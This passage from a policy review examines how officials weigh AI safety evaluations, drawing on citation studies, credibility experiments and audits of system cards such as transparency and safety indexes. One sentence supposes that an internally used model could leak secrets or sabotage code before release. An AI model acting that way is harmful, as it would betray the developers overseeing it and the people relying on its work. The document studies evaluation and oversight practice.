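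Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that the few papers both sides cite tended to be older, have more academic citations and receive more media attention. They were also less likely to be preprints, though preprints made up only a few per cent of either group. Computer science had one of the lowest rates of overlap, at 20 to 25% of the level expected if party did not matter, while economics reached about half.

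This is discouraging for safety evaluations, which are recent, mostly unreviewed and often closest to computer science. However, the congressional documents end with the Congress of 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT and most system cards existed. Legislators had said little about advanced AI by then, and the two parties may not have settled into opposing positions on it. The low overlap in computer science might also come from disputes over other subjects such as online privacy. In the AI comments, by contrast, about two in five research citations were to preprints, which suggests that older studies of policy documents are a poor guide to the evidence officials now receive about AI.

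### Citing a source without acting on it

Even a complete count of citations would not show how officials used the research. Mokarrama and Alhoori (2025), in *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents*, describe three commonly distinguished uses. Use is instrumental if a study directly changes a decision, conceptual if it gradually changes how officials think about a problem, and symbolic if officials pick it to support a position they already hold. The citation might look the same in all three cases. One Australian study they review, of policy documents on compensation for transport injuries, found that every reference supported the policy in question.

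Mokarrama and Alhoori also used language models to compare the text of research on young people with that of the policy documents that cited it, and concluded that most of the research was relevant to the documents. This makes careless or padded citations less of a worry, at least in that field. But a study chosen only because it agreed with a decision already made would also be relevant, so the test can't distinguish symbolic use from other kinds of use.

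Love's study of federal rules gives a more direct measure. It found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. According to Tran and colleagues, agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. US law requires agencies to respond to significant comments, so citing a comment and explaining why they disagree helps them defend the rule in court.

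Commenters may also be writing for a court. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, report that well-resourced interest groups submit enormous comments that seem designed for "packing the record" ahead of a lawsuit. An evaluation cited in such a comment may be meant for a judge, whether or not anyone at the agency reads it.

Love found changes in a third of cases, which is a substantial share, although some of those changes might have happened without the comments. Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* covers rules with large economic effects and reports that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, much more often than requests to change substance. An AI evaluator who asks an agency to correct a technical definition may therefore do better than one who asks for a stricter limit on dangerous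 capabilities.

Some researchers treat citation as a sign of influence. Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, measured how responsive the US Securities and Exchange Commission was to members of Congress by whether its final rules cited their comments. The commission was more likely to cite higher-quality comments, but no more likely to cite comments from committee chairs or members of the majority party than those from other members. This is evidence that good comments get attention, but if agencies often cite comments they reject, it does not show that good comments change rules.

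For AI, nobody can yet run Love's test on most of the comments that Tran and colleagues collected, because many of the calls for comment have not led to a regulation. Citations can also understate influence, because officials may change their minds after reading an unpublished evaluation in confidence, or hearing its results in a briefing, and never be free to cite it.

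## Experiments on which sources officials believe

Researchers can test how much a source's name influences officials by giving randomly chosen groups of them the same evidence and changing only the name on it. Surveys and citation counts cannot separate the influence of the name from the quality of the work, because respected institutions may also do better research.

### The same text under a different name

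Doberstein (2017), in *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, asked policy analysts in the government of British Columbia, Canada, to rate the credibility of research summaries on the minimum wage and income splitting (a tax policy that lets couples share income). The research came from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The analysts used a four-point scale, from "very credible" to "not credible at all". Half of the analysts saw the true authors' names. For the other half, Doberstein randomly reassigned the names and left the text unchanged.

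Analysts may rate a university's paper above a think tank's because the paper has better data or because they prefer universities. An experiment can separate these explanations by showing two groups of analysts the same text under different names. Analysts are randomly assigned to the groups, so the groups should not differ on average in expertise or politics. If their ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the name caused the difference.

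Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein's account of the experiment, describes a paper on the minimum wage by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank. Under the institute's name, the paper had the lowest average credibility rating of all the minimum-wage research. When analysts believed that University of Toronto academics had written it, the odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300%. For a paper that was actually from the University of Toronto, the odds of a higher rating fell by 68% when it carried the name of a left-leaning think tank.

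The effects are very large for a change of name, but changes in odds sound bigger than the changes in probability they describe. If an analyst had an even chance of rating a paper at least "somewhat credible", a 300% increase in the odds would raise that chance to 80%, and a 68% decrease would lower it to about 24%.

Overall, analysts found academic research the most credible, followed by think tanks and then advocacy groups such as business federations and labour organisations. *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (Doberstein 2017) repeated the experiment in three more provinces and confirmed the result. Analysts found sources they perceived as more ideological much less credible. An earlier conference paper, *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein 2016), reports on 701 analysts in four provincial governments.

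The experiment can't show what analysts infer from an institution's name. "University of Toronto" may suggest peer review, technical training or political neutrality, and only the first would give analysts a reason to trust an academic's preprint less. The analysts also read only short excerpts, and their ratings had no consequences. In their jobs, they might use a report they distrusted if a minister had asked about it.

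Doberstein thinks analysts are prudent to be wary of organisations whose findings always match their ideology. But he thinks analysts may rely too much on the source's name and too little on the content, and may accept academics' work without enough scrutiny.

### What officials click on

Only one of these experiments concerned AI policy. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with fact sheets, and a control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Schiff and Schiff also varied whether the emails stressed technological competition or ethics. They counted an office as engaged if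 someone clicked through to the material, or registered for or attended a webinar on AI for legislators.

Expert information increased engagement by 28% compared with the control emails, and stories increased it by 34%. The researchers' later essay, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), gives 30% for stories. These are relative increases, so if 5% of control offices had engaged, a 34% increase would bring that to 6.7%, and most offices would still have ignored the email. The researchers concluded that stories were as effective as expert information at getting legislators' attention. Offices engaged more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states with less experience of AI policy. The ethical and economic versions of the emails did equally well.

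A click shows that something in an email interested someone in the office, possibly an aide. It doesn't show that anyone read the fact sheet, believed it or changed a vote. Some of the increase may also have come from what the links offered, since a story or fact sheet about AI gives people more reason to click than an organisation's home page. But clicks have an advantage over survey ratings, because the legislators were dealing with their ordinary email and had no reason to give a respectable answer.

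A message can also attract policymakers' attention while reducing their support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) reported that stories can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. An evaluator who opens a briefing with a frightening anecdote about an AI model might therefore get officials' attention but fail to persuade them.

In *What Drives Politicians to Act on Climate?*, Pereira, Perez and colleagues (2026) measured both politicians' interest and their commitment. In 2021 a research programme at the University of Oxford invited politicians from 1,651 local governments in six Western countries to a webinar on cutting carbon emissions. Some invitations came on behalf of a climate scientist and others on behalf of a fellow politician. Five days after the webinar, the organisers sent a link to register a pledge in a United Nations campaign.

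The scientist attracted more interest from politicians than their peers did, contrary to the researchers' expectations, but the extra interest did not lead to pledges. US officials were the exception. They responded less positively to the scientist, and the researchers suspect this is because climate change is more politicised in the United States. If they are right, an AI scientist's standing with legislators may depend on whether AI safety becomes a partisan issue.

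The messenger can also matter for reasons unrelated to expertise. Hawkins, in *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge*, describes a trial that offered more than 2,000 Peruvian officials a website summarising over 400 studies. Officials showed far more interest when the message came from American students than from Peruvian ones. The sender's gender made no difference, and neither did telling officials that others were interested.

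### Whether evidence changes beliefs and decisions

Research can change what governments do, at least when the action is simple. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020) worked with an association of Brazilian municipalities to run experiments covering 2,150 of them. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of studies of policies' effects, valued studies with larger samples more, and changed their beliefs when they heard the findings.

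The second experiment tested whether research changes officials' decisions. The researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and later checked which municipalities were sending them. Learning about the research made municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send the letters. This is a much stronger result than a click, because government practice changed. But reminder letters are cheap, and a mayor can introduce them without passing a law or confronting an industry. Rules for AI developers usually require both, so evaluators probably can't expect an effect much larger than 10 points.

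Officials who change their minds may still do so in a biased way. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) showed results from studies of development programmes to policymakers, practitioners and researchers, including 180 people at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Policymakers initially expected better results than the other groups did and were more certain of their views, although they said they knew less about the programmes.

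Participants changed their estimates more when a result was better than they had expected than when it was worse. They also paid little attention to confidence intervals, which show the range of values that the data reasonably support. For example, a finding that a programme raised school enrolment by 10 percentage points deserves much more weight if the interval runs from 9 to 11 than if it runs from 1 to 19, but participants responded to such results in much the same way. Reviewers criticised GPT-4's report for including too few uncertainty estimates, but readers like these might not have noticed.

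It is less clear how the preference for good news would apply to AI. An official who hopes to attract AI companies may be readier to accept a reassuring test than a worrying one. But people who use benchmarks told Hardy and colleagues that they gave more weight to bad scores. These interviews don't refute the experiment, because the interviewees had different jobs from the experiment's participants and nobody randomised what the interviewees saw.

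### How officials weigh the numbers

Officials can also respond too weakly to large differences between results. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked 192 US federal employees in 22 agencies to value programmes whose impact varied (participant figures from the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*). They measured elasticity, the percentage by which a valuation rises when impact rises by 1%. Valuing programmes in proportion to their impact would give an elasticity of 1. The employees' elasticity was 0.33, so they valued a programme with 10% more impact only about 3% more.

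One aid showed programmes side by side, and the other combined several features of a programme's impact into a single figure. Together they raised officials' sensitivity to impact, measured as an elasticity, by 0.20 on average, to about 0.53. Members of the public started lower, at 0.21, and gained about as much. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports that officials with more self-reported evaluation experience were no more sensitive to impact than others, so hiring people with an evaluation background might not solve the problem. Toma and Bell attribute part of the weak response to impact to the difficulty of assessing complex information.

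*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a more recent experiment on whether officials care how researchers obtained a result. In November 2025, 1,713 US local officials compared pairs of invented programmes on housing, crime or staff wellbeing. They saw tables listing 15 features of each programme and its evaluation, which the researchers varied at random, and said which programme, if either, they would recommend. The table below shows how much some of the features mattered.

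| Difference between programmes | Increase in the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable political conditions | 8.9 |
| Low cost instead of high cost | 5.7 |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | 4.2 |
| Sample of 5,000 people instead of 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus groups | 2.2 (not statistically significant) |

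Participants gave a large effect the same weight whether it came from focus groups or a randomised experiment. They also rated studies with large effects as more rigorous, by about a third of a standard deviation, although the methods were no better on average. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect. It is worrying because it suggests that officials may not discount a dramatic result from a weak test.

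Programmes with large effects were also over 10 points more likely to be recommended when the table gave the effect as a percentage change instead of a change in percentage points. Similarly, if a model's success rate on hacking tasks rises from 2% to 4%, an AI evaluator can truthfully report either a rise of two percentage points or a 100% increase.

The sample was unusual. Fewer than 1% of the almost 228,000 local government employees who were emailed took part, nearly three-quarters of participants were Democrats or leaned that way, and only 2.5% held elected office. The participants' indifference to sample size also contrasts with the Brazilian mayors' preference for larger studies, possibly because the mayors were choosing which research to learn about, whereas the Americans were choosing a programme and had 14 other features to consider. The American experiment did not vary who had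 carried out the evaluation, so it can't show whether a trusted evaluator would have mattered more than the method did.

### From these experiments to system cards

None of these experiments showed officials the results of an AI safety evaluation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed officials' attitudes toward AI in 2022 and 2023 but did not test how they respond to evidence.

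The finding most likely to apply to AI safety evaluations is that a publisher's name can change how credible the same text seems. Doberstein found this on two subjects and again in further provinces, and the effect does not seem specific to wages or tax. Officials will probably also pay more attention to a striking result than to the method behind it, since participants did so even on housing and crime, where they had more experience to draw on than most officials have with AI. The size of these effects for system cards is unknown.

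Officials might trust a system card less because a developer wrote it, but this is conjecture. Doberstein's sources included business groups, which did badly, but no company reporting on its own product. Evidence from the public suggests that officials would be less trusting. In a Pew Research Center survey, 58% of US adults said they trusted research less if an industry group had funded it. Smithsonian Magazine's *People Don't Trust Scientific Research When Companies Are Involved* describes an experiment in which people thought less of research projects on trans fats and genetically modified foods when a company was involved, even as one of several partners. However, officials may regard an AI developer as the leading expert on its own model, which few people would say of a food company.

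The penalty might also depend on the result. Officials might more readily believe a developer that reports its own model is dangerous, because it appears to be speaking against its own interest. Or they might suspect it of advertising how powerful the model is, like the ministerial staff who asked whether Claude Mythos Preview was just hype.

Officials may rely more on a source's name when the content is technical. A civil servant can form some opinion of a summary about the minimum wage without knowing who wrote it, but may have no idea whether a test for deception in AI models is any good. Toma and Bell's finding about complexity is consistent with this, although they did not study names. But a name helps only if the reader recognises it. Many officials have probably never heard of METR or Apollo Research, so a careful third-party report might gain little from its author's independence.

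The lack of competing documents is the hardest difference to allow for. Doberstein's analysts read several pieces of research on the same subject and could prefer one to another. On the day a developer releases a model, its system card may be the only account of the model's risks. An official who distrusts the card could ask for a government test, wait for outside evaluators or rely on it anyway, and a credibility rating does not predict which. A side-by-side comparison also needs a second document, and the previous model's card could serve only if the developer ran the same tests in the same way.

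Researchers could settle some of this by adapting Doberstein's design. They could give officials one page of real test results and randomly attribute it to the developer, a third-party evaluator, UK AISI or a university. Half of the participants would see reassuring results and the rest would see worrying ones. Participants would rate the page's credibility and then decide whether to demand further tests. Few officials read system cards as part of their job, probably too few for such a trial, so the researchers would have to recruit legislators' aides and civil servants from related fields such as cybersecurity.

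## Audits of what system cards and safety reports contain

Officials who judge a safety evaluation by its contents depend on what the publisher chose to include. Several research teams have scored large numbers of system cards and safety reports. Most of these scores measure how much a company discloses, so a company can score well by fully describing a badly designed test.

### What developers report about social impacts

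*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest of these studies and covers social impacts such as bias, privacy and energy use. The researchers collected the reports that developers published when they released 186 models, along with 183 sources that appeared after release. Outsiders produced 152 of the later sources and developers produced 13. In the remaining 18, a developer tested its own models alongside other companies' models.

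The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on each of seven topics. A report scored 0 if it left the topic out and 1 if it only mentioned it, for example by saying that the company checks for bias. It scored 2 if it gave a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context. Developers' reports averaged 0.72 and outside evaluations 2.62. The table shows the scores for OpenAI's models. An outside study of several models counts more than once in the last column.

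| Topic | OpenAI's own reports (average score) | Outside evaluations (average score) | Number of outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.47 | 2.8 | 103 |
| Sensitive content | 1.29 | 2.8 | 263 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 1.18 | 3.0 | 76 |
| Privacy | 0.47 | 2.5 | 31 |
| Environmental costs | 0.29 | 2.6 | 12 |
| Financial costs | 0.24 | 1.0 | 33 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.24 | – | 0 |

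Part of the gap comes from how the researchers gathered the documents. They searched for outside papers topic by topic, so a paper was usually included because it tested that topic, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every topic it skipped. They also kept only peer-reviewed papers. The averages are therefore good evidence that developers leave topics out, but weaker evidence that a developer's bias test is less thorough than an academic's when both exist.

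Outside evaluators cannot fill some gaps in developers' reports, because only the developer knows how much it paid the people who labelled its training data or how much electricity a training run used. Only 12% of developers' reports covered data and moderation labour, and outside evaluators wrote almost nothing about it.

Some companies used to report more. Google's report on PaLM 2, a model from May 2023, received the top score on five of the seven topics, while its report on Gemini 2.5 received the top score only on privacy. Average scores for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. The overall average has moved less steadily, reaching a low of 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 and recovering to 0.66 the following quarter.

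An official worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons will learn little from these scores. The researchers read reports by UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research but did not score them, because those reports mostly deal with risks other than those scored. They also did not judge whether any test was sound. Staff of Hugging Face and EleutherAI helped to write the study, which included both organisations' models, but the results show no sign of favouritism, since both scored below OpenAI.

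### What the Transparency Index counts

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined disclosure more broadly, scoring 13 companies on whether they disclose each of 100 particular facts. Of these 100 indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use.

The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36, and this group includes the developers whose models worry officials most.

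The average in 2024 was 58, but the researchers have since rewritten the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall does not show that companies became that much more secretive in a year. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes the change in criteria when it reports the drop. Individual companies' scores are a better guide, though the new indicators affect them too. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points, OpenAI lost 14, Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37.

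Mistral's fall may partly reflect how much work it put into the index. In 2024 every company in the index submitted a report on its own practices. In 2025 six companies, including Mistral and Anthropic, did not, and the researchers had to gather the information themselves. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. However, Anthropic lost only five points, so a missing report does not always lead to a large drop.

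According to the index, companies usually reported testing for risks, but they often gave too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests, and only some let outsiders test their models before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer.

Only five of the 100 indicators deal directly with risks and their evaluation, so a company could in principle score 95 without earning a point on any of them. A company earns as much credit for disclosing how much water it used in training as for releasing the code and prompts behind its risk tests. Officials should therefore look up the few relevant indicators and ignore the total.

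The ranking also partly reflects who a company's customers are. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford CRFM, reports that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing the resources behind their models. The four may face more questions from customers, or have fewer secrets worth protecting from competitors.

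University researchers produce the index, with advice from an outside board. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finished scoring. A colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' conduct as well as their disclosures. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to governance. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from system cards, research papers, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to zero for an F, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores to get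 the overall score.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
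| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- | F |

The risk assessment column is the most useful for readers of system cards because it covers the tests that companies ran on their flagship models. The reviewers found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on its model. In these trials, some people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others without it, which shows whether the model makes a difference. Almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Some outside testers, including testers of OpenAI and Google DeepMind models, had accepted payment from the developer.

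Small differences in the overall grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. (The report's text gives it a C+ in one place, but its table and the Axios news report *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) give a C.) Since the previous edition, the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and either change could move a score by that much. Reviewers also chose how much weight to give each indicator. Scientists who review the same manuscript often disagree, but readers of the index cannot check whether these reviewers did, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

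The institute is also a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so it has its own views on what companies should do. Much of its money comes from a cryptocurrency donation by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. At least two of the indicators do not measure how well a company tests its models. One is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another gives credit for answering the institute's own survey, which only five of the nine companies did.

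A company could get a high grade from the Future of Life Institute without being safe, because the institute cannot check what companies tell the public and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A low grade is also ambiguous, because a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would look much like one that doesn't test at all. Officials with the power to demand documents could find out whether the company tests, so a low grade is a good reason for them to request those documents.

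Axios led its story on the index with the finding that companies had weakened earlier safety commitments. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

### Evidence from models in use

System cards mostly describe tests done before a model's release, and research by the big developers has a similar emphasis. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, drawn from the generative AI research that five companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on training models to behave as intended and on testing them before release. Work on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

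The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words related to medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and other areas where deployed models might do harm. These words appeared in only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of the universities'. After adjusting for authors from other institutions, six company papers and 16 university papers dealt with behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion. None covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families had already sued a chatbot company over harm to teenagers.

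These percentages measure topics more than methods. A paper that tests a model on medical exam questions would count towards the 4%, although it contains no evidence from a hospital. The researchers also asked two AI models to estimate how many of the papers on testing and evaluation dealt substantively with models in use. Their estimates ranged from 15% to 35%, with little difference between companies and universities. These estimates are closer to what an official would want to know, but they are rough because the two models worked from titles and abstracts and at first left many papers unclassified.

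Strauss and colleagues blame the gap partly on unequal access to data. Developers have records of how millions of people use their models and where the models fail, while outsiders rely on press reports of incidents and a few collections of published chats. Developers also have reason not to publish studies of these records, since the findings could help someone sue them.

The study left out system cards, so it does not show how much evidence from deployment they contain. Companies sometimes publish such evidence elsewhere, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done in reports on people who misused their models. But those reports describe cases that the company caught and chose to publicise, so they can't show how often misuse succeeds. The Transparency Index found that companies were especially secretive about how people use their models and what effects this has.

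The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded the work of Strauss's team, which belongs to a project that promotes disclosure by AI companies. The team recommends giving outside researchers access to usage records, with privacy protections and some legal immunity for the companies. The recommendation fits the project's mission, but it also follows from the evidence, because tests that end before a chatbot's release can't show whether it harms lonely teenagers over six months.

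### Long documents in many places

Even a system card that contains the right evidence may be too long for an official to use. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, both from the first half of 2026, are each more than 200 pages long. At two minutes a page, reading one would take nearly seven hours, and comparing two models would take an aide most of two working days.

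*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), written when reports were much shorter than they are now, reviewed 37 proposals for documenting AI and 22 studies of how such documentation works in practice. It concluded that no single document can serve every reader. Technical reports of more than 50 pages, such as those for GPT-4 and Llama 2, were valuable to AI researchers but might not be accessible to anyone else.

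Cutting system cards to 20 pages would be a poor solution, because the details an expert needs to check a test are usually cut first. A separate summary for officials would help more, but the developer would choose which results to include, and an official who read only the summary might never learn about a worrying result on page 150. Intermediaries can write summaries too, but their work can also become long. For example, the grading sheets behind the AI Safety Index take up 85 pages.

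Officials also have to find the documents. No common index lists every system card, and developers spread their results across cards, technical reports, blog posts and policy pages. Reuel and colleagues had to search each developer's website by hand, and sometimes found test results that appeared in blog posts but not in the main reports. Wan and colleagues used AI agents to look for companies' disclosures. The agents found useful material, but the researchers still reviewed every item.

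Academic databases can miss research that AI companies publish themselves. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from Anthropic in OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of research, so they had to collect the papers from the company's website. A parliamentary librarian who searched only OpenAlex could wrongly conclude that Anthropic, one of the most prominent AI developers, had published no safety research.

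Companies can also change what they disclose. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but not in 2025. Developers sometimes revise or replace a system card after release, so two officials who cite "the system card" may have read different versions. Saving a dated copy avoids this problem.

### When the report comes after the model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It published a short one 22 days later and a more detailed report 34 days after the release. In the meantime, people used the model without an official account of its risks.

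In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its 2024 AI Seoul Summit commitments. Leading developers had promised at the summit to assess severe risks and be open about how they did so. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI. It had earlier explained the missing card by calling the March release experimental.

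Google's reply that testing had taken place does not address the complaint in the parliamentarians' letter, which was that the public could not see the results when the model came out. Both claims may be true. The "experimental" label is a weak excuse, because a model's potential for misuse depends on who can use it. The excuse would be stronger if Google had limited access to a small group of testers.

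A department choosing a model for next year's contract could easily wait 34 days, but that would be too long for a regulator deciding whether to object to a release, or for a journalist or legislator who wanted to ask questions while the launch was still news.

Even a report published on release day can come too late, because companies often use a model internally first. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A model used inside a company could leak secrets or sabotage code before the public knows it exists. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside tests related to internal use, so the others may not have done better.

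The audits also take time to produce. The 2025 Transparency Index took a year, and a company may well replace its flagship model sooner. An official can use such an index to learn about a company's habits but needs the latest system card to learn about its current model.

### Why developers leave details out

Developers most often defend secrecy by saying it prevents misuse, protects trade secrets and keeps tests valid. Each of these reasons can justify some omissions, but companies leave out more than these reasons justify.

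The danger of misuse is a convincing reason to withhold the questions and answers from a biological weapons test, or working code from a test of hacking ability. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of questions, the pass rate, the model version or the testers' qualifications. None of these would help an attacker much, and readers need all of them to interpret the result.

Protecting trade secrets is a reasonable ground for withholding a model's design and exact training data mix, which a competitor could copy. It is a weaker ground for withholding safety tests, since a rival gains little from learning how a company measured deception. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM is not competing to build the most capable model, so OpenAI or Google might lose more by following its example. Some secrets also belong to other companies.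 A developer at a non-profit told Reuel and colleagues that some computing providers will not reveal a data centre's postcode, which makes emissions hard to calculate.

Companies have a persuasive reason to keep test questions secret, since later models might learn them in training. They could still publish a few sample questions, their scoring rules or a test they have retired. The risk of contamination also does not explain why no company in the Transparency Index adequately reported the overlap between its training data and its tests. A developer that keeps questions secret to avoid contamination should be willing to report how much it found.

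Developers gave less flattering reasons in a small number of anonymous interviews that Reuel and colleagues conducted in September 2025. One said that companies often run evaluations only if these "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that companies played down work on bias because of the political climate. Another said that companies did not report environmental impacts because they did not want to look bad. The sample was too small to show how common these motives are, but people have little reason to invent them about their own industry.

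Some omissions have innocent causes. Interviewees also said that many social impacts had no good tests, and that some organisations lacked the staff to run the tests that existed. In such cases a developer could write that it had not tested for a risk, and why. When a system card doesn't mention a risk, readers often can't tell whether the developer didn't test for it, tested and found nothing, or found something it preferred not to publish. Reporting templates could require developers to say which, and regulators can ask them directly.

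## Methods for screening and summarising unreviewed evaluations

Librarians and AI researchers have written checklists that can help officials decide how far to rely on a system card or an evaluator's report. Like the audits of system cards, most of these checklists measure how fully a document reports its methods, not how good the tests were, but they are useful for working out what to ask a developer.

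### A general checklist for grey literature

Jess Tyndall of Flinders University in Australia wrote the best-known general tool, the *AACODS Checklist* (Tyndall, 2010). Imperial College London's library guide calls it one of the most popular ways to appraise grey literature. The reader answers yes, no or unsure to questions under six headings. The table summarises each heading and gives a difficulty in applying it to system cards.

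| Heading | What the reader checks | Difficulty with a system card |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Whether the author or organisation is reputable, experienced and cited by others | A large developer passes easily |
| Accuracy | Whether the document states an aim and a method and keeps to them, and whether it has had peer review | Readers can see the method but rarely whether the testers followed it |
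| Coverage | Whether the document states its limits | The card may never mention a risk that the developer did not test |
| Objectivity | Whether the author's standpoint is clear and the presentation balanced | The standpoint is obvious, but readers cannot see which results the developer left out |
| Date | Whether there is a clear date that relates to the content | The date may not identify the version of the model that the developer tested |
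| Significance | Whether the document adds something unique or changes a current view | Almost any card for a new model passes, because it may be the only source |

An aide with no training in AI can work through these questions. One that is especially useful in a legislature is whether a secondary document, such as a policy brief about a technical report, describes the original fairly. The reader should check this against the original.

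The checklist leaves large gaps for AI tests. It has no questions about who paid for the work, how many times the testers ran the test or how uncertain the result is. Its "authority" heading also directs readers to the publisher's reputation, which already strongly influenced the policy analysts in Doberstein's experiments. Tyndall partly anticipates the problem by advising readers to appraise an unpublished study with the tools they would use for a published study of the same kind. For an AI safety evaluation, that means a tool designed for AI tests.

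A reader with only a few minutes could use SIFT, which stands for stop, investigate the source, find better coverage and trace claims to their original context. *Challenges in Evaluating the Quality and Credibility of AI-Generated Grey Literature* (Savić, 2025) describes it as a quick check before reading a source closely.

### Audit Cards and the rules that governments have written

The most useful tool for judging an evaluation's independence is the audit card, proposed by Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Audit Cards*. It is a short statement about the circumstances of a test, published as a separate document or as a section of a longer one. The researchers drew its contents from 25 earlier papers and refined them in interviews with ten experts. The card covers six features, and auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit limitations throughout.

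The researchers then examined 21 governance frameworks to see whether each one required or recommended disclosure of these features. The table gives the results.

| Feature | What the auditor should disclose | Frameworks that call for it (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 11 |
| What | The scope and purpose of the evaluation, and what would make it out of date | 15 |
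| How | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 13 |
| Access and resources | The auditors' access to the model, and their time, money and computing power | 2 |
| Integrity | How someone selected and paid the auditors | 8 |
| Review | Any independent review, and how readers can get errors corrected | 16 |

Few frameworks covered access and integrity, although both matter a great deal to a sceptical official. If testers fail to make a model do something dangerous in two days, that is much weaker evidence of safety than if they fail in two months.

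Only six of the survey's 21 entries were government rules or proposals, and one of those was a Brazilian bill. Six were company policies, and the other nine included summit declarations, guidance from METR and the International AI Safety Report. Of the government entries, only the EU's covered more than two features. The researchers scored the EU partly on a March 2025 draft of its code of practice, and the American entry was an executive order that has since been repealed, so the survey is a record of early 2025. A single point in the scoring could reflect either a detailed duty or a brief recommendation.

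Staufer and colleagues used the card to score 20 reports from developers and evaluators, which did worst on the same two features. A report gets full marks for the item on outside review if it openly states that it had none and explains why. Asking auditors to fill in the card instead would take time that small evaluators may not have.

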